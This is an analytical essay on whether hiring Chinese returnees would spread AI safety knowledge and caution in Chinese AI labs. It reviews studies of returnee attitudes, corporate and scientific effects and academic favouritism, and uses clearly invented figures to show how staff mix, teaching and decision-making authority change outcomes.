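Social scientists have compared Chinese returnees in foreign policy, business and science with people who stayed at home or stayed abroad. They usually find differences, and sometimes find that returnees change the organisations they join. The results depend heavily on where people went and how much authority they had when they came back. None of these studies measured views on AI, and most looked at outcomes that employers already wanted, such as profits or citations. Simple arithmetic suggests that hiring more returnees would barely raise a lab's average knowledge of AI safety unless they taught their colleagues or took senior posts.

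### Attitudes after studying in Japan and Canada

The closest research to work on risk views is about returnees' views on foreign policy. In *Images of the World*, Han and Zweig (2010) used surveys of 1,381 people who had returned from Japan and 529 from Canada. They compared these with answers from middle-class respondents to a 2006 national survey, most of whom had not studied abroad.

The returnees were more willing than the middle class to help poorer countries and less nationalistic, and the gap was wider on nationalism. Han and Zweig show the size of these gaps only in a chart, and the scoring may account for part of them. Returnees answered on a five-point scale and the middle class on a four-point scale, so Han and Zweig multiplied the middle-class scores by 1.25. If the four options ran evenly from strong disagreement to strong agreement, a returnee who disagreed with a nationalist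 statement scored 2, while a middle-class person who gave the same answer scored 2.5.

Nobody asked the returnees for their opinions before they left China. Han and Zweig acknowledge that people who go abroad may already be internationalists, and that the more nationalistic students may be more likely to return.

Comparing the two groups of returnees removes part of this problem, because everyone in both had chosen to leave. More than 55 percent of returnees from Canada would use military force if necessary to protect China's interests, compared with 43 percent of returnees from Japan. Those from Canada also felt more hostile towards Japan than the middle class did. Han and Zweig suggest that the freedom to read about Chinese-Japanese relations while in Canada may have hardened their opinions, although students with different views may also have chosen different countries.

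The host country may also shape views on AI risk. The comparison is loose, though, because Chinese schools teach children about Japan from an early age, while many researchers first encounter arguments about loss of control as adults. Opinions formed in adulthood may change more easily during a few years abroad, or fade more easily afterwards.

### Directors and executives

Successful companies may attract returnees, so a simple comparison could make it look as if returnees caused success that came before them. *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards* (Giannetti, Liao and Yu, 2014) reduces this problem by using the fact that Chinese provinces began offering tax breaks, housing and other benefits to distinguished returnees at different times, such as 1999 in Guangdong and 2005 in Shanghai. Most directors live in the province where their company has its headquarters, so each scheme gave local companies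 more returnees to choose from, for reasons that had little to do with any one company's prospects.

The data covered 32,823 directors of 1,667 listed companies from 1999 to 2009. In an ordinary regression, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of directors with foreign experience was associated with a tiny rise of 0.05 standard deviations in a company's ratio of market value to book value. When Giannetti and colleagues used only the variation from the provincial schemes, the effect was 0.78 standard deviations, enough to move a company from the median to just above the 80th percentile.

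They attribute the difference to the schemes' focus on exceptional people, who had more to offer than the average returnee. Provinces might also have helped businesses in other ways at the same time. Giannetti and colleagues tested for this, partly by comparing companies within the same province, but concede that they can't rule it out.

They also tried to separate the effect of foreign experience from that of talent. Companies expanded their sales and acquisitions in the particular countries where their directors had studied or worked, which talent alone wouldn't explain. By the same logic, someone who tested models for dangerous abilities at Google should be able to set up similar tests at Moonshot, while someone who made Google's models run faster would bring back a different skill.

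Every owner, however, wants higher profits. Safety testing uses chips and time and can delay a launch, so a lab has less reason to adopt it than a practice that raises profits, even when a new colleague knows how to do it.

Corporate social responsibility is a better parallel because it can cost a company money to benefit other people. Wu, Zhang and Li (2024), in *Diversity of returnee executives' foreign experience and corporate social responsibility performance*, studied 776 listed companies from 2009 to 2018. For each company, they averaged the number of developed countries its returnee executives had lived in. Each additional country was associated with a social-responsibility rating 1.85 points higher the next year, on a 100-point scale. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 12, so the effect is small.

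The result could partly reflect whether a company had any returnees in management, and may not be an effect of variety. More than half of the observations scored zero on the measure, meaning those companies had no returnee executives, and the main model doesn't control for that separately. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether returnee executives help, and some found that they held back companies' social efforts.

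Wu and colleagues had no equivalent of the provincial schemes to deal with self-selection, so they used a statistical method that builds a substitute from patterns in the data. This gave a somewhat larger effect of 2.8 points, but it rests on assumptions that are hard to check. They traced the improvement to donations and green innovation. A company can donate without postponing a product, so executives who favour donations might still refuse to delay a model.

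### Scientists and their contacts

Research on returning scientists is more useful for studying their exposure to ideas than their views on risk. Cao, Baas and colleagues (2019), in *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System*, tracked researchers through a large publication database. In 2017, 14 percent of returnees' papers were among the most cited 10 percent worldwide, compared with 9 percent for China as a whole. The gap doesn't measure what foreign experience adds, because the most talented scientists may have been the ones who went abroad. Cao and colleagues discuss this possibility but don't correct for it.

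Their findings on contacts are more relevant. Returnees published about 13 percent of China's papers but 27 percent of those with foreign coauthors. Returnees from the United States continued to work mainly with Americans, and those from Europe mainly with Europeans. Returnees at AI labs probably keep in touch with old colleagues too, but companies restrict what employees can share. Two chemists can exchange a draft, but an OpenAI employee who described an unreleased safety test to a friend at Tencent could lose their job.

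A study of the government recruitment scheme Young Thousand Talents shows that the effects of resources can be mistaken for personal qualities. According to Physics World, the 339 returnees in the study were 27 percent more productive than scientists with Chinese surnames who stayed overseas. But Times Higher Education reported that the returnees "barely outperformed" that group once the study accounted for funding and team size. The study didn't compare them with home-trained scientists. Even so, a returnee's safety group at a Chinese lab could do impressive work mainly because the lab gave it people and chips.

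Returnees may also help colleagues with whom they never write a paper. The Stanford brief from SCCEI links one additional returnee at a typical institution to about 17 percent higher research quality, measured by citations, among local scientists who had no returnee or foreign coauthors. The economists controlled for the institution's existing strength, but a department that is improving quickly might attract returnees and also produce better work without their help. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and weak or absent in the life sciences.

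Chemists have a reason to copy a technique that gets their papers into better journals. A home-trained engineer gains no such advantage from adopting a colleague's worries about AI, and may find them inconvenient before a launch. Practical safety methods should spread more easily, especially those that also make a product more reliable.

### What more returnees would do to the average

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 25 percent of a lab's 200 researchers are returnees and the rest are home-trained. If 60 percent of the returnees and 40 percent of the home-trained researchers know the safety literature, that is 30 of 50 returnees and 60 of 150 home-trained researchers, or 45 percent of the lab.

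Suppose the lab now replaces 40 home-trained researchers with 40 returnees, which raises the returnee share to 45 percent. If the newcomers are typical of their group, 54 of the 90 returnees and 44 of the 110 home-trained researchers know the literature, or 49 percent of the lab. That is only eight more people than before, although the share of returnees has almost doubled.

The average changes by the change in the returnee share multiplied by the gap between the groups, and 20 percent of 20 points is four points. Even replacing every home-trained researcher in a lab with a returnee would only raise the share who know the literature from 40 to 60 percent. Knowing the literature also doesn't necessarily mean worrying about it. If half of those who know it are worried, which is another invented figure, the four-point rise in knowledge becomes a two-point rise in concern.

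Teaching can make the effect much larger or remove it entirely:

| Invented scenario | Know the literature at 25% returnees | Know the literature at 45% returnees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody teaches anyone | 45% | 49% | 4 points |
| Each returnee who knows it teaches one home-trained colleague who doesn't | 60% | 76% | 16 points |
| Everyone who knows it teaches one colleague who doesn't | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
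| The same, with a second round of teaching | 100% | 100% | None |

Returnees make the most difference when only they teach colleagues about the safety literature. If home-trained colleagues teach it too, everyone soon knows about it, whatever the hiring mix. Real labs are unlikely to reach the point where everyone knows about it, because busy engineers forget what they hear or never listen.

In a lab where one person decides on releases, replacing that person could change every release. Under the invented figures, replacing a home-trained decision-maker with a returnee raises the chance that the decision-maker knows the literature from 40 to 60 percent, even though the average across 200 researchers rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

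One appointment has a smaller effect when several people make decisions. Suppose five leaders vote, their knowledge is independent, and the lab takes the literature seriously only if at least three of them know it. Five home-trained leaders would have that majority 32 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with a returnee would raise the figure to 39 percent, and replacing all five would raise it to 68 percent. If leaders hire people they already agree with, their knowledge would not be independent, so a real committee might behave more like one person.

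### From opinions to conduct

Research on ordinary companies supports this distinction between staff and leaders. *Managerial Foreign Experience and Outward Foreign Direct Investment* (2019) found that managers' foreign experience was associated with more investment abroad only when the returnees held senior positions and the state didn't own the company. Rank seems to matter less for patents. Qiao and Morrison (2024), in *Returnees and innovation*, studied 2,499 listed companies and found that those with more returnee employees and technical staff tended to patent more. Working abroad mattered more than studying abroad.

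Engineers can improve an invention in their own work, but they can't order a company to build a factory in Vietnam. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab, whether home-trained or a returnee, could write a better safety test without much permission, but would need authority to decide that a bad result should stop a launch.

That authority could belong to a chief executive, a release committee or the head of a safety team. It matters most when its holder can delay a model's release over the objections of the people selling it. A lab could employ 50 worried researchers and still release on schedule if their role was only to advise. A cautious executive may also achieve little without test results, because product managers will ask what exactly is wrong with the model.

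Producing those results takes staff and computing power. A safety team needs to run the model many times, try to make it misbehave, and repeat the work after engineers attempt a fix. It also needs early access, because a team that receives the finished model two days before launch can write a report but probably can't change the model. When chips are short, someone senior has to protect the team's share.

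Staff must also be able to deliver bad news without damaging their careers. A researcher whose evaluation depends on benchmark scores takes a risk by telling a manager that the highest-scoring version is unsafe. Some returnees may find this easier because they could get another job abroad or at a rival lab, but others may feel more at risk, especially if colleagues already regard them as outsiders.

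In research on companies, Wu and colleagues argue that returnees often lack domestic networks and an accurate sense of what officials expect, which makes them less effective. Giannetti and colleagues think weak local ties can be useful because they give directors less reason to please politicians. A returnee who heads a safety team might therefore be freer to object but less able to persuade others.

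Wu and colleagues also argue that executives' personal values matter less where the government gives them little discretion, although their evidence for this is weak. The social contract that Wang described after the lab tour, in which engineers leave AI's purpose to the state, would similarly limit discretion. Returnees might then influence how a lab tests for misuse but have little say over whether it should build superintelligence.

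### Academic lineage

Researchers need a job, chips or money before they can influence a lab. In *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)*, a conversation from Afra Wang's newsletter, Wang says that a person's university, adviser and patron determine their access to computing power, capital and local government support. Du Lei, an investor, explains in the same conversation that investors can't easily judge who is capable, so they rely on pedigree.

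Experience with very large training runs strengthens the habit. Du guesses that only a few hundred people worldwide have trained models on roughly ten thousand chips, and that most of them know each other as former colleagues or teachers and students. When a company must decide whether to spend $20 million on a training run, it wants someone who has done such a run before. Those people attract resources wherever they go, so they gain more experience.

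This filter can also favour home-trained researchers. Du names Tsinghua's Yao Class as a mark of good lineage, so a Yao Class graduate who never left Beijing may have a better chance of leading a Chinese lab than a returnee from an obscure American department. Du thinks Silicon Valley works in much the same way.

Ties between teachers and students could help safety ideas spread if a respected teacher cares about them. Andrew Yao's students benefit from his reputation, and there is a good chance they have heard his warnings. But investors who choose people for their record in building models aren't choosing them for their views on risk. If a leading adviser thinks safety research is a distraction, the same kind of network will help students who agree.

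Chinese science offers harder evidence that connections affect who gains power. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2018) studied elections to the country's two main academies of science and engineering. Candidates from the same hometown as a member of the selection committee were 39 percent more likely to be elected. This advantage came entirely from the stage that includes a face-to-face meeting. Winners with these ties were half as likely as other winners to have a high-impact publication. Election was also associated with about $9.5 million more in annual funding for the winner's institution.

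*Gender-specific favoritism in science* (Bao and Huang, 2024) found that ties through a college or employer can lead to favouritism, as a shared hometown can, and that some kinds of tie benefit men more than women. Foreign experience may be less useful than local connections in this system. Cao and colleagues cite research on holders of a prestigious professorship, which found that time abroad made little difference early in their careers and slowed some of their careers later.

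By 2023, more than 82 percent of the academies' elite scientists had earned their highest degree in China, according to Udesky (2026), *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad is falling*. But only about a quarter of the members in the study, which went back to 1905, had never done full-time research overseas, so many members with Chinese doctorates must have worked abroad later. AI start-ups are younger than the academies and compete for customers, so they may care less about connections. Still, returnees who know a great deal about safety could remain far from the decisions if they lack the right connections.

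### Returnees who make a lab less cautious

Working at an American lab can teach researchers to worry about AI, but it also teaches them to compete on benchmarks, release dates and the size of training runs. A Chinese company that recruits from OpenAI or Google probably wants those skills, and may get the competitive habits too. A returnee who saw their American lab go ahead with a launch despite colleagues' concerns might conclude that safety teams are mostly for show.

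Close contact can also produce informed scepticism. Someone who has seen several confident predictions of disaster fail may discount the next one, while a home-trained colleague hearing the argument for the first time finds it alarming. If 40 percent of home-trained staff and 30 percent of returnees were worried (both figures are invented), raising returnees from 25 to 45 percent of the lab would lower the share of worried staff by two percentage points.

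Politics may push returnees in the same direction. In 2018 the American government began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many scientists of Chinese descent. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) found that returns to China were already increasing and sped up after the campaign began, except among junior life scientists. When Zhu Songchun announced that he was leaving Los Angeles, an article widely shared on Chinese social media sarcastically thanked Donald Trump for sending such scientists home.

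Researchers who felt unwelcome in the United States might distrust American arguments for slowing AI down, particularly while the US government restricts China's access to chips. They could see a proposed pause as an attempt to keep China behind. The preference for military force among returnees from Canada shows that living in a liberal country doesn't reliably make people more trusting of foreigners.

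Returnees who resent a government don't necessarily resent their former colleagues, though. Someone who left California because of an investigation may still agree with what a safety researcher at Berkeley told them. People who leave over politics, visas or ageing parents do so for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, so they may bring home a wider range of views on it than researchers who moved to build a more powerful model.
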